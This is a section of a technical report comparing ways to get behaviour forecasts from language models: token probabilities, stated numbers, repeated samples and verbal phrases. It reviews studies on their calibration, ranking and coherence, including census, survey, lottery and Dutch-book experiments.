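Many testers label the answers A and B, but models tend to favour one letter or position regardless of the answer. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the labels swapped and average the two forecasts. Suppose a model would give a person a 0.20 probability of yes if the labels had no effect, but the label A adds 1 to the log-odds of the answer next to it. The forecast is 0.40 when yes is A and 0.08 when yes is B, and the average is 0.24. If the label adds 4, the forecasts are 0.93 and 0.005, and the average is 0.47. Averaging stops the forecast from favouring one answer, but a strong label effect pushes everyone's forecast towards 0.5. Averaging the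 log-odds gives back 0.20 in both cases, provided the label effect is a constant shift in log-odds.

Some closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's interface (API), don't return token probabilities. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, obtained them through the APIs of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Necessary for What?* uses the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4.1 but only the top 5 for the newer GPT-6.1 Terra. When a model gives almost all its probability to Yes, No may not be among those five. Rescaling over the labels that remain then gives a forecast of exactly 1, and the log loss is infinite if the person doesn't act. The same study compares Claude with the other models only on the direction of effects, presumably because it had no comparable probabilities for Claude.

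Some APIs hide the probabilities but let the user add a constant to the logit of a chosen token through the *logit_bias* setting. Plaud and colleagues show how to use this setting to test whether the hidden probability of yes is at least t. The user subtracts ln(t/(1 − t)) from the logit of Yes and has the model give its most likely answer. For t = 0.2, this means adding 1.39, and if the model then answers Yes, its original probability was at least 0.2. Ten such tests, each halving the remaining range, give the probability to within about 0.001.

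A tester who only wants the Brier score needs just one question per person. For each person, the tester draws t at random between 0 and 1 and uses the question to find out whether the hidden probability is at least t. The penalty is 2(1 − t) if the person acted and the probability was below t, 2t if the person didn't act and the probability was at least t, and 0 otherwise. The expected average of these penalties is the Brier score. This shortcut raises the variance per person by at most 1/3, so with 1,000 people it adds no more than about 0.018 to the standard error. That is too much noise to distinguish two similar models, but a badly calibrated model would still show up.

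### Stated numbers

Any model that returns text can state a number. Cruz and colleagues asked directly for the probability that a person's income was above $50,000. Their prompt already contained the "0." that begins the answer, so the model couldn't answer 1. Their program then took the most likely numeric token twice to complete the number.

Taking only the likeliest number throws information away. A model may give a probability of 0.6 to writing 30%, 0.3 to writing 20% and 0.1 to writing 70%. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, average over all the candidates:

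forecast = Σ w_i × r_i / Σ w_i,

where r_i is a number the model might write and w_i is the probability of the token for it. In the example the forecast is 0.31 instead of 0.30. The weighted standard deviation, here about 0.14, shows how much the candidates differ.

Soru and Marshall tested this on 72 forecasts of news events. Their system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o and 0.25 for always answering 50%. But it also looked up recent news and corrected its numbers with a function fitted on other events, so the result doesn't show how much the averaging contributed. For forecasts about people, the more likely benefit is better ranking, because averaging can separate people to whom the model would otherwise give the same round number. The method needs token probabilities. Without them, a tester can ask for the number several times and take the mean.

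### Repeated answers

Sampled frequencies are also available from any model, as long as each repetition starts in a new conversation. If the model says yes with probability q, the standard error of the share of yes answers in n repetitions is

√(q(1 − q)/n).

If the model says yes with probability q = 0.3, the standard error of the forecast is 0.14 with 10 repetitions and 0.05 with 100. This noise also worsens the expected Brier score by q(1 − q)/n, where n is the number of repetitions. With 10 repetitions that is 0.021, which is more than the gap between many models in published comparisons. When the behaviour is rare, the forecast can also be 0 even though the model sometimes says yes. If it says yes 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 50 repetitions will contain no yes.

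If the model answers immediately with a single token, asking it repeatedly is a slow way to estimate the token probability. When the model reasons in writing first, repetition becomes a different method, because it averages over many pieces of reasoning, while the token probability depends on the one piece that came before it.

The share also depends on the sampling *temperature*, a number by which the program divides the log-odds before drawing an answer. (The arithmetic is the same as in temperature scaling, but here the user chooses the value without looking at outcomes.) Suppose the token probability of yes is 0.8. Sampling will then produce a yes 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5, 67% at 2, and always at 0. According to Liu and colleagues, APIs allow temperatures from 0 to 2, though some stop at 1. A sampled frequency therefore means little unless the study gives the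 temperature.

Repeating the question doesn't help if the model nearly always gives the same answer. Instruction-tuned models often do this, as the simulated respondents in the earlier vaccine survey did. Researchers call it *mode collapse*. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a proposed remedy called "verbalized sampling", in which the model writes several answers at once and gives a probability for each. Its developers mainly tested whether the answers became more varied, which is a weaker requirement than matching how often people act.

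### The census experiment

Cruz and colleagues compared token probabilities and stated numbers on a large scale in 2024, and much of the later work builds on their results. Their program, folktexts, turns records from the American Community Survey into prompts. Each prompt lists facts about one US resident surveyed in 2018, followed by a question with two possible answers. In the main task, the facts are age, sex, race, place of birth, education, marital status, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours and relationship to the head of the household. The question is whether the person earned more than $50,000 in the past year, which isn't a behaviour but poses the same forecasting problem.

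Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models with 2 billion to 141 billion parameters on 160,000 people, of whom 37% earned more than $50,000. Eight were base models, eight were their instruction-tuned versions, and one was GPT-4o mini. None was trained on the task. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees (XGBoost) to data on 1.5 million other people. The token probabilities are averages over both label orders. The table shows some of the larger models, and we added the row for a constant forecast.

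| Forecaster | ECE, token | ECE, stated | Brier, token | Brier, stated | AUC, token | AUC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (tuned) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (base) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

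| Comparison | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 0.37 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 |

The token probabilities rank people well. Every language model in the table has a higher AUC than the logistic regression, which was trained on 1.5 million examples. But they are poor as probabilities. Five of the nine tuned models have a worse Brier score than predicting 0.37 for everyone.

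Base models are underconfident, giving nearly everyone a probability close to 0.5, while tuned models are overconfident and give many people a probability close to 0 or 1. Cruz and colleagues measure this by taking a model's average confidence in the likelier answer and subtracting the share of those answers that are right. For Llama 3 70B, the difference is −0.07 before instruction tuning and +0.22 after. The AUC is 0.86 in both cases, so instruction tuning made this model's probabilities much more extreme without improving its ranking.

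Label effects could explain some of the crowding of forecasts around 0.5, since averaging over swapped labels pushes them towards that value. But label effects can't explain the worst result in the study, where the tuned Gemma 2B gave practically everyone a probability of 1 of earning more than $50,000. It did this in both label orders, so it must have favoured the answer itself rather than its label. Cruz and colleagues don't report how strong the label effects were.

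Cruz and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning leads to extreme forecasts only when the description is informative, in which case it might be harmless. They gave the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added the other facts two at a time. Both versions gave less confident forecasts with less information, as they should. But the tuned version's forecasts were much more spread out at every step, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

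Asking for a number lowered the ECE of eight of the nine tuned models. The tuned models' average fell from 0.32 to 0.19 by our calculation, while the base models' average stayed at about 0.20. GPT-4o mini's improvement mattered most in practice, because its stated numbers have a Brier score of 0.16, better than the logistic regression's.

AUC was usually slightly lower with stated numbers than with token probabilities, by about 0.01 to 0.04 for most of the larger models. This is probably because of ties, since token probabilities vary continuously but the stated numbers took only a few values. If two people have token probabilities of 0.62 and 0.58 but the model writes 0.6 for both, AUC counts the pair as half right.

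Folktexts has four more tasks: employment, public health insurance, commutes longer than 20 minutes, and whether someone aged 18 to 35 changed address in the past year. Stated numbers were better calibrated than token probabilities for tuned models on nearly all of them, but had lower AUC on all except employment. The change-of-address task is the closest to this report's subject, and the models barely distinguished people who had moved from those who hadn't. Their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 for token probabilities and between 0.48 and 0.54 for stated numbers, compared with 0.61 for logistic regression and 0.74 for XGBoost.

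The tuned Mixtral 8x22B's ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.05 when it stated a number, and its Brier score fell from 0.40 to 0.20. But about 27% of these people had moved, and a forecast of 0.27 for everyone also scores 0.20. Calibration alone would have hidden the fact that the stated numbers did no better than this constant forecast. They improved the score mainly by being less extreme.

**Gaps between racial groups.** The tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the largest gaps between Black and Asian respondents. Among the other models, excluding Gemma, tuned models' forecasts for Black respondents were too low relative to those for White and Asian respondents, while base models' forecasts were too high.

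The gaps in forecast error between racial groups may be mostly a by-product of forecasts that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Suppose 25% of one group and 50% of another earn more than $50,000, and a model gives everyone 0.45. Its forecast is 0.20 too high for the first group and 0.05 too low for the second, even though it ignores race. A model whose forecasts are too extreme errs in the opposite directions. Cruz and colleagues offer a similar explanation and found that, of the ten facts, race had the smallest influence on the models' rankings. If they are right, deleting race from the prompt would do little to reduce the gaps, and better calibration would do more. Using stated numbers did reduce the gaps for GPT-4o mini.

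**Newer models.** All 17 models date from 2024 or before. The closest study to a rerun, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), covers many more datasets, but its models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are barely newer. It also found good rankings and poor calibration, but the forecasts were often too high or too low across a whole dataset, rather than too extreme at both ends. So a user can't assume that pulling an instruction-tuned model's forecasts towards the middle will be enough to correct them.

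*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tests later models' stated confidence on a different task, labelling text, and reports an ECE of 0.316 for GPT-5-mini and 0.290 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Park and colleagues report a more encouraging result that concerns people. Claude Opus 5.5's probabilities for survey answers agreed closely with observed frequencies. Neither study tested models on the census tasks.

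### Coins and opinions

The poor token probabilities could mean that models lack information about how often people earn or do something, or that they have it but their answers don't reflect it. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) used a biased coin to distinguish between these explanations. They gave the model the coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for H and T should have matched the number in the prompt, but they were far off. When the model wrote out 30 flips or stated the distribution, the result was much closer.

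A model asked for one flip has to choose a letter, and its instruction tuning may not have rewarded it for choosing H exactly 30% of the time. Similarly, when a model is asked whether a person will do something, "no" may be its best guess, and its certainty about what to write may have little to do with the chance that the person acts.

Meister and colleagues then tested the model on real opinions, using 100 questions on which American groups disagree, 100 on which countries disagree, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The model had to forecast the distribution of answers in a group, such as Republicans. The study measured error by the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast and real shares of each answer. For a yes/no question, this is the absolute difference between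 the forecast and real shares of yes.

| Model | Stated | 30 answers in a row | Token | Token, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

The raw token probabilities of all three models had a larger error than giving every answer the same probability, which has an error of 0.363. GPT-4's were the worst of the three, even though its stated distribution was the best. Temperature scaling did little for Llama but fixed most of the problem for the two OpenAI models, which means that their token probabilities were mainly too concentrated.

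Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a "knowledge-to-simulation gap", and put it at 9% to 44% of the error for stated distributions. Part of this gap is sampling error in the second column, because even a perfect simulator's thirty answers would differ from the true distribution by 0.115 on average.

Stated distributions also contain mistakes that changing the format won't remove. On the American questions and the books, GPT-4's error was 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed the same distributions. Meister and colleagues don't consider this much of an achievement, since people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other political party. Models also relied on stereotypes. When asked to answer as Democrats, they chose "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time on average, while real Democrats chose it 12% of the time. Showing the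 model five similar questions with the group's true answers reduced this error considerably.

### What a model answers and what it estimates

In *Speak vs. Know*, published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to three open models. On average, the answer with the highest token probability differed from the one with the highest stated percentage in 37% of cases. For a yes/no question, such a disagreement would put the two forecasts on opposite sides of 0.5, so accuracy and F1 would change as well as calibration.

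Liu and colleagues call the token probabilities the model's *behaviour distribution* and the stated percentages its *knowledge distribution*, although a stated percentage is also just something the model writes. They compare the distributions by *normalized entropy*, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. The average was 0.77 for people, between 0.83 and 0.87 for the stated percentages and between 0.17 and 0.51 for the token probabilities. The advantage of the stated percentages in this test was therefore that they spread probability about as widely as people's answers. Neither method was consistently better at picking the most common answer.

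A forecast can score better because it is spread out, even if it contains little knowledge. The stated percentages of one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, matched opinion in Mongolia better than in 64 of the other 65 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Both the model's percentages and Mongolians' actual answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the answer options.

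Liu and colleagues propose a compromise:

mixture = w × (token probabilities) + (1 − w) × (stated percentages),

with a single weight w, fitted so that the mixture usually keeps the model's likeliest token as its likeliest answer. Over six models and three sets of survey questions, the share of cases in which it did so rose from 71.6% for the stated percentages to 95.6%. The average distance from people's real answers also rose, from 28.8 to 33.8 percentage points. This trade makes sense for someone who wants to describe how simulated respondents will behave. For someone who wants to know what real people will do, it makes the forecast worse, and the stated percentages are the better choice.

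### Where instruction tuning helps and hurts

The studies so far suggest that instruction tuning makes a model's token probabilities less accurate. Hu and colleagues tested how tuning affects forecasts when base and instruction-tuned models each use the method that suits them. Their benchmark, SimBench, combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. The model forecasts the distribution of a group's answers. A perfect forecast scores 100, a forecast no better than giving every answer the same probability scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

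Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models and asked the tuned models for percentages. They first compared the two methods on several tuned models, and stated percentages scored better every time. The tuned models' token probabilities often scored far below 0.

The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Letting a model reason before it gave percentages made little difference. Claude's score fell to 39.5, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1. Models did better on opinions than on choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas, so good results on surveys may not carry over to behaviour.

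Hu and colleagues compared the scores of the base and instruction-tuned models in 13 pairs, grouping the questions by how much people disagreed. Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94) and reached zero at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes/no question is a split of about 24 to 76. Above that, tuning lowered the score.

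They attribute this to the two kinds of training. A base model is penalized heavily whenever it gives a low probability to the text that actually follows, so it has to spread its probability over everything people might write. Later training rewards answers that people rate highly, and a model can get that reward by always giving one good answer. Their statistical analysis splits the total effect of instruction tuning into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following the question better, and a loss of 1.7 points from narrower distributions.

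The tuned models stated percentages and the base models didn't, so some of the tuned models' loss on divisive questions could come from the format rather than the tuning. If the pattern holds for yes/no behaviour, tuned models should do better on rare acts, where most people do the same thing, and base models on close calls such as turnout in a low-interest election. This is a guess, because SimBench doesn't test forecasts for individuals.

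Centaur, which was trained on psychological experiments, started from the same Llama base model as an ordinary instruction-tuned chatbot. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench and the instruction-tuned Llama scored 16.6, both better than the base model. Centaur improved by keeping the base model's spread on divisive questions, while the instruction-tuned Llama improved by doing well on questions where people agree.

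### A binary answer, a percentage or a choice with confidence

One study, *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025), suggests the opposite. It used 1,000 choices between two gambles described in words, without figures. For example, one option might promise steady but modest rewards and the other a small chance of something bigger. About 31 people made each choice for real money, and the task was to forecast the share who took option A.

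In one part of the study, a language model answered as a participant in three formats. It chose A or B, gave its preference for A as a percentage, or chose and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Marantz and Plonsky combined the answers from repeated runs. They used 900 of the choices to fit a regression that mapped the combined answers to the shares of people who chose each option, and tested the forecasts on the other 100.

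| Format | Mean squared error, test | Mean squared error, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 0.0172 | 0.0181 |
| Choice with confidence | 0.0233 | 0.0197 |
| Percentage | 0.0283 | 0.0288 |
| All three combined | 0.0170 | 0.0174 |

The plain choice did best, and the percentage did clearly worst, trailing in both columns. With only 100 test cases, the gap between the first two formats could be luck, and it is much smaller in cross-validation on the other 900.

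This result conflicts with the earlier ones less than it seems to. The prompt asked how strongly the model itself preferred an option, not how many people would choose it. Every format also went through a regression fitted to human choices, which would remove much of any miscalibration. The comparison therefore mostly reflected how well the answers sorted the gambles, and stated numbers tended to do worse on that measure in the census study too.

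The ranking of formats also changed when Marantz and Plonsky gave the simulated participants personalities, such as pessimistic or regret-averse ones. Choice with confidence then did best, though the overall error was higher (0.0220). Fine-tuning gave the lowest errors. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the 900 choices and asked what percentage of the population would choose A, had an error of 0.0121. Up to 0.008 of each error is unavoidable noise, because there were only about 31 people per choice.

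### When each method did best

The token probability is the better choice for a base model. Asking the base models in the census study for a number didn't improve their average calibration, and it lowered the AUC of seven of the eight.

Stated numbers did best for instruction-tuned models whose forecasts are used directly, in the census study, in Meister and colleagues' surveys and in SimBench. The question should ask about the person or the population, not the model's own preference. Token probabilities, if the API returns them, would usually work slightly better for someone who only needs to rank people, for instance to decide whom to call first.

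The choice of method matters less when the user can correct the forecasts using known outcomes. In the text-labelling study, the uncorrected ECE for Gemma 2 9B was 0.105 for scores from the answer's token probabilities, 0.459 for the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and 0.400 for stated confidence. After a simple correction, all three were at or below 0.031, and the Brier scores lay between 0.227 and 0.240. Token probabilities were the best calibrated before correction, so stated numbers aren't always better, even for tuned models.

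Repeated answers have had the least testing. They did well on the lotteries after a correction, and they may be useful for models that reason at length and whose token probabilities are unavailable. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models solved mazes by exchanging either their chosen moves or probabilities, taken both from stated numbers and from shares of repeated answers. Uncorrected stated probabilities were often no more useful to the partner than the move alone, and correcting them helped consistently. Mazes have right answers, so these results may not apply to personal decisions such as whether to move house. To compare stated numbers with repeated answers on such decisions, a tester would have to try both on the same people with a current model.

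## Why a stated number may not be a probability

Suppose a model is given a description of a woman and writes that there is a 70% chance she will vote. Readers tend to conclude that the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to her voting. They are assuming that the model answered the question they asked, that its numbers together follow the rules of probability, that a different wording of the question would have produced much the same number, and that the model uses the scale finely enough to distinguish 70% from 65%. If the model writes "likely" instead, they must also assume that it uses the word as they do.

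### What the number is about

If a model answers "70%" when asked whether a woman will vote, the number could be the share of women like her who vote, which is what the user wants. It could also be how sure the model is of its answer, how well voting fits the type of woman described, or how willing to vote she would say she is. A model may be almost certain that 30% of men like the one described will move house this year, so "almost certain" and "30%" are both right, as answers to different questions. A program that records "No, 90%" as a 0.9 probability of moving mistakes the model's confidence in its answer for the probability of the event. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mismatch with a distribution of outcomes and a mismatch between confidence and correctness as separate kinds of miscalibration.

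A model's stated confidence in its own answer can behave very differently from a probability. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen reasoning model 1,500 factual questions sixteen times each and had it state the probability that each answer was correct. Only one answer to a question can be right, so the probabilities of the different answers should add up to 1. Their sum differed from 1 by about 5 on average, which is possible only if the model was highly confident in several rival answers. Such a number looks more like an endorsement of whatever the model has just written than a probability. For behaviour, it seems safer to ask directly for the probability that the person acts than to ask for a yes or no and then for confidence in that answer.

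Role-play adds the persona's willingness to the possible meanings. *InsurAgent* (2025) studied purchases of flood insurance and found that models playing the customer gave identical probabilities across very different profiles. It also compared Llama 3.3 70B's estimates for people with one known characteristic with benchmark purchase probabilities:

| Characteristic | Llama's estimate | Benchmark |
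|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 0.850 | 0.269 |
| Rents home | 0.815 | 0.113 |
| Lives on the water | 0.900 | 0.394 |
| Lives 5–10 miles from the coast | 0.800 | 0.242 |
| Lives more than 60 miles from the coast | 0.800 | 0.133 |

A stated 0.8 may be closer to how sensible a purchase sounds than to how often people make it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) suggests a reason for such errors: training text records what people say, including what they intend to do, but doesn't directly record what they do. According to the paper, questions about what a simulated person has just done are much more reliable than questions about future choices.

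A model's judgement of the same fact can change with the point of view it is asked to take. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether a reply had persuaded the writer of an online post, either by playing the writer or as an observer. They reported persuasion less often as observers. Most features of the text also affected the observers' judgements in a more human way, but the effect of the reply's length was less human.

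### A behaviour and its opposite

Suppose a user asks a model "Will she vote?" and "Will she abstain?" in separate conversations, and it answers 0.8 and 0.35. She will do exactly one of the two, so the probabilities must add up to 1, but these add up to 1.15. At least one answer is therefore wrong, and the two errors total at least 0.15 whatever the true probabilities are.

If these probabilities were used as betting prices, a ticket that pays €1 if she votes would cost €0.80, and one that pays €1 if she abstains would cost €0.35. Anyone who bought both would spend €1.15 and get back €1, whatever she did. A set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side is called a *Dutch book*. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities rule out such bets exactly when they are *coherent*, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all.

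The usual repair, *renormalizing*, divides 0.8 and 0.35 by their sum, 1.15, which gives 0.696 and 0.304. This assumes that both numbers were too high by the same proportion, so it takes about 10 points off the larger and 5 off the smaller. Averaging 0.8 with 1 − 0.35 instead gives 0.725 and assumes that both were too high by the same number of points. If the model handles one wording well and misreads the other, it would be better to use only the answer to the wording it handles well. The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which assumption is right.

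The table gives the squared errors, added over both questions.

| Repair | Vote, abstain | Penalty if she votes | Penalty if she abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800, 0.350 | 0.163 | 1.063 |
| Divide by the sum | 0.696, 0.304 | 0.185 | 0.968 |
| Average | 0.725, 0.275 | 0.151 | 1.051 |

Averaging lowers the combined penalty on the two questions whether or not she votes, while dividing by the sum raises it if she votes. Averaging can still worsen the score on one of the questions. If she votes, 0.8 scores better than 0.725 on "Will she vote?"

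Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tested renormalizing on dice, where the true probabilities are known. Gemma 2 9B gave probabilities for 1,728 questions and their opposites, and each pair's sum differed from 1 by 0.13 on average. Renormalizing, which divides each probability by its pair's sum, reduced that difference to 0.002, but the mean squared error against the true probabilities rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.065. Presenting both events in one prompt and letting the model reason before answering improved both accuracy and coherence.

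When newer models rate both a statement and its negation, their answers range from nearly perfectly consistent to plainly contradictory. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether each of three labels applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. Over 480 such pairs, the sum of the stated probabilities differed from 1 by 0.122 on average, compared with 0.293 for token probabilities. Most stated pairs summed to nearly 1, but in 47 the model rated both the statement and its negation as more likely than not, and in 10 it rated both as less likely than not.

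GPT-5 did far better in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), which compared it with people. The study used the answers of 553 Americans who had estimated, before the 2020 election, how likely Biden and Trump were to win certain states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions once for each participant, playing someone of the same age, gender, education and state. The sum of its probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the participants.

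However, GPT-5 had its seven most recent answers in context, and the six questions about single states came first. It could have produced the second number by subtracting the first from 100. (The people also answered these questions in one block, but didn't do this.) The result shows that GPT-5's answers follow the rule when the related answer is in context. It is weaker evidence about questions asked in separate conversations, which is how a forecaster would normally ask them.

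### Two things together

A person can't be more likely to both move house and change jobs than to move house. Giving the combination the higher number is the *conjunction fallacy*, and people commit it often, especially when the extra detail fits the description of the person. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, participants read a description of Linda that matched the stereotype of a feminist, and rated "feminist and bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller".

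In the election study, people gave a higher number for two states together than for at least one of the two alone in 58.5% of cases. GPT-5 did this in 18.8% of cases. For most of these questions, it could no longer see its answers about single states, which may be why it was less consistent here than on negation. Knowing the election result doesn't seem to explain its low rate, because the rate was 12.9% when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about unnamed candidates in 2028.

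A full test of coherence covers all the relations among a set of events at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave fifteen models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day, each in a separate session. They computed the largest profit, per unit staked, that someone betting against the numbers could guarantee. This profit equals the smallest change that would make the set coherent, where the size of a change is the most that any one number moves. In the voting example the profit is 0.075, because lowering both numbers by 0.075 is enough to make them coherent.

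The average ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So for Mistral's model, at least one probability in a typical set would have to change by about 20 points. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), though Brier scores varied much less across models, from 0.197 to 0.216.

One of GPT-OSS-120B's worst sets shows how such errors can arise. It gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of returns, which sum to 0.7833, but 0.8167 to the two combined. These numbers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model had apparently counted days in the 60-day record in each session, and one count didn't match the other two. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Repeating the separate questions and averaging the answers helped little, because 95% of the answers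 were identical in all five runs.

### Wording and irrelevant details

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of the notes made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent. The worst were a remark that the user felt optimistic and a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%". Irrelevant details could raise the incoherence about tenfold. The gut feeling probably pulls the forecasts for an event and its opposite both towards 0.7, so that they add up to more than 1.

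Relevant information could also raise incoherence. Naming the company raised it, and adding a news headline raised it further. A more detailed description therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's numbers more consistent. This doesn't show that a long life history makes forecasts of behaviour less accurate, since the headline may have improved accuracy while making the answers less consistent.

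How a prompt introduces a fact also affects how much the fact changes a model's stated probability. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, models read a description of a scene and gave the probability of a statement about it, with or without one further sentence. That sentence began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol moved an average of 25.3 points with the first wording and 19.9 points with the second, in the direction that human annotators had marked as correct. The difference between the two wordings was statistically significant in 13 of 15 model configurations, and ranged from 2 to 9 points in those 13.

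Giving hearsay less weight is reasonable, but moving the forecast in the wrong direction is harder to justify. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in 9.2% of cases with the first wording and 11.7% with the second. If some prompts in a behaviour dataset contain "she voted in 2022" and others contain "she says she voted in 2022", part of the difference between the forecasts for two people may come from the phrasing.

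A stated number can also be misleadingly stable. When Matta and colleagues paraphrased factual questions, the model's stated confidence changed by only 0.025 on average, while the sampled frequency of its answers changed by 0.163. The stated confidence had little room to vary because it was almost always near its maximum. A useful check on behaviour forecasts is to reword the question, reorder the facts and compare the resulting changes with the differences between people. If rewording moves a typical forecast by 10 points and most people's forecasts lie within 10 points of one another, much of the ranking of people comes from the wording.

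### Round numbers and endpoints

Models often use little of the scale when they state a probability. In Li and colleagues' study, Qwen3.8-27B's 960 stated answers took only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, 25% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, as were 30% of Qwen3 8B's and 42% of OLMo 2 7B's. A forecast that starts at 100% can't rise when the model is given information that makes the event more likely.

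Rounding alone does little harm if the behaviour is common. Moving a correct probability to the nearest multiple of five changes it by at most 2.5 points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score. But if the base rate is 2%, the nearest choices are 0% and 5%. A forecast of 0% has an infinite log loss if anyone acts, and a forecast of 5% is two and a half times the base rate. Rounding also creates ties like those in the census study. For example, people at 3% and 7% both round to 5%.

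An answer of 50% can mean either an even chance or "I don't know". When few people act, a 50% that means "I don't know" is scored as a forecast that was far too high.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the model not to favour round numbers unnecessarily. This instruction might change a forecast from 70% to 67%, but the added precision is informative only if people with a 67% forecast act less often than people with a 70% forecast.

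Averaging several estimates from a model makes extreme answers less common, but it can also make the model less sensitive to evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* asked models for five estimates with weights and took the weighted mean. The share of extreme answers fell to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% for OLMo 2. The average movement in response to new information also fell, only from 25.3 points to 22.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol, but from 20.0 to 6.3 for OLMo 2, the smaller model. Much of OLMo 2's apparent gain in moderation therefore came with a loss of sensitivity.

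### "Likely", "possible" and "unlikely"

Some models answer in words, which an analyst has to convert to numbers before scoring. People don't agree on the conversion. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects the numbers people gave such words in earlier studies. In one study, the mean for "likely" was 0.72. In another, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.55 to 0.85.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions of probability, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers closely matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people did to most of the others, including "unlikely". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged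 about 51 for the models and 37 for people. An analyst who used the human figure to convert a model's "possible" to a number would therefore lower the forecast by about 14 points.

The models' words were more consistent with one another than people's. The values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for models and 85 for people. Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word meant. Most models came reasonably close to the original number, but a few did no better than chance.

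*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4, choose among seven phrases to describe predictions about subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurants. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same input, but they didn't reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities, and the subject affected their choices. Giving them the probability directly reduced the subject's effect but didn't remove the errors. If a forecaster wants a number, it's better to ask for one than to convert from words, because a conversion table that works for one model or subject may not work for another.

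### If the number is only a score

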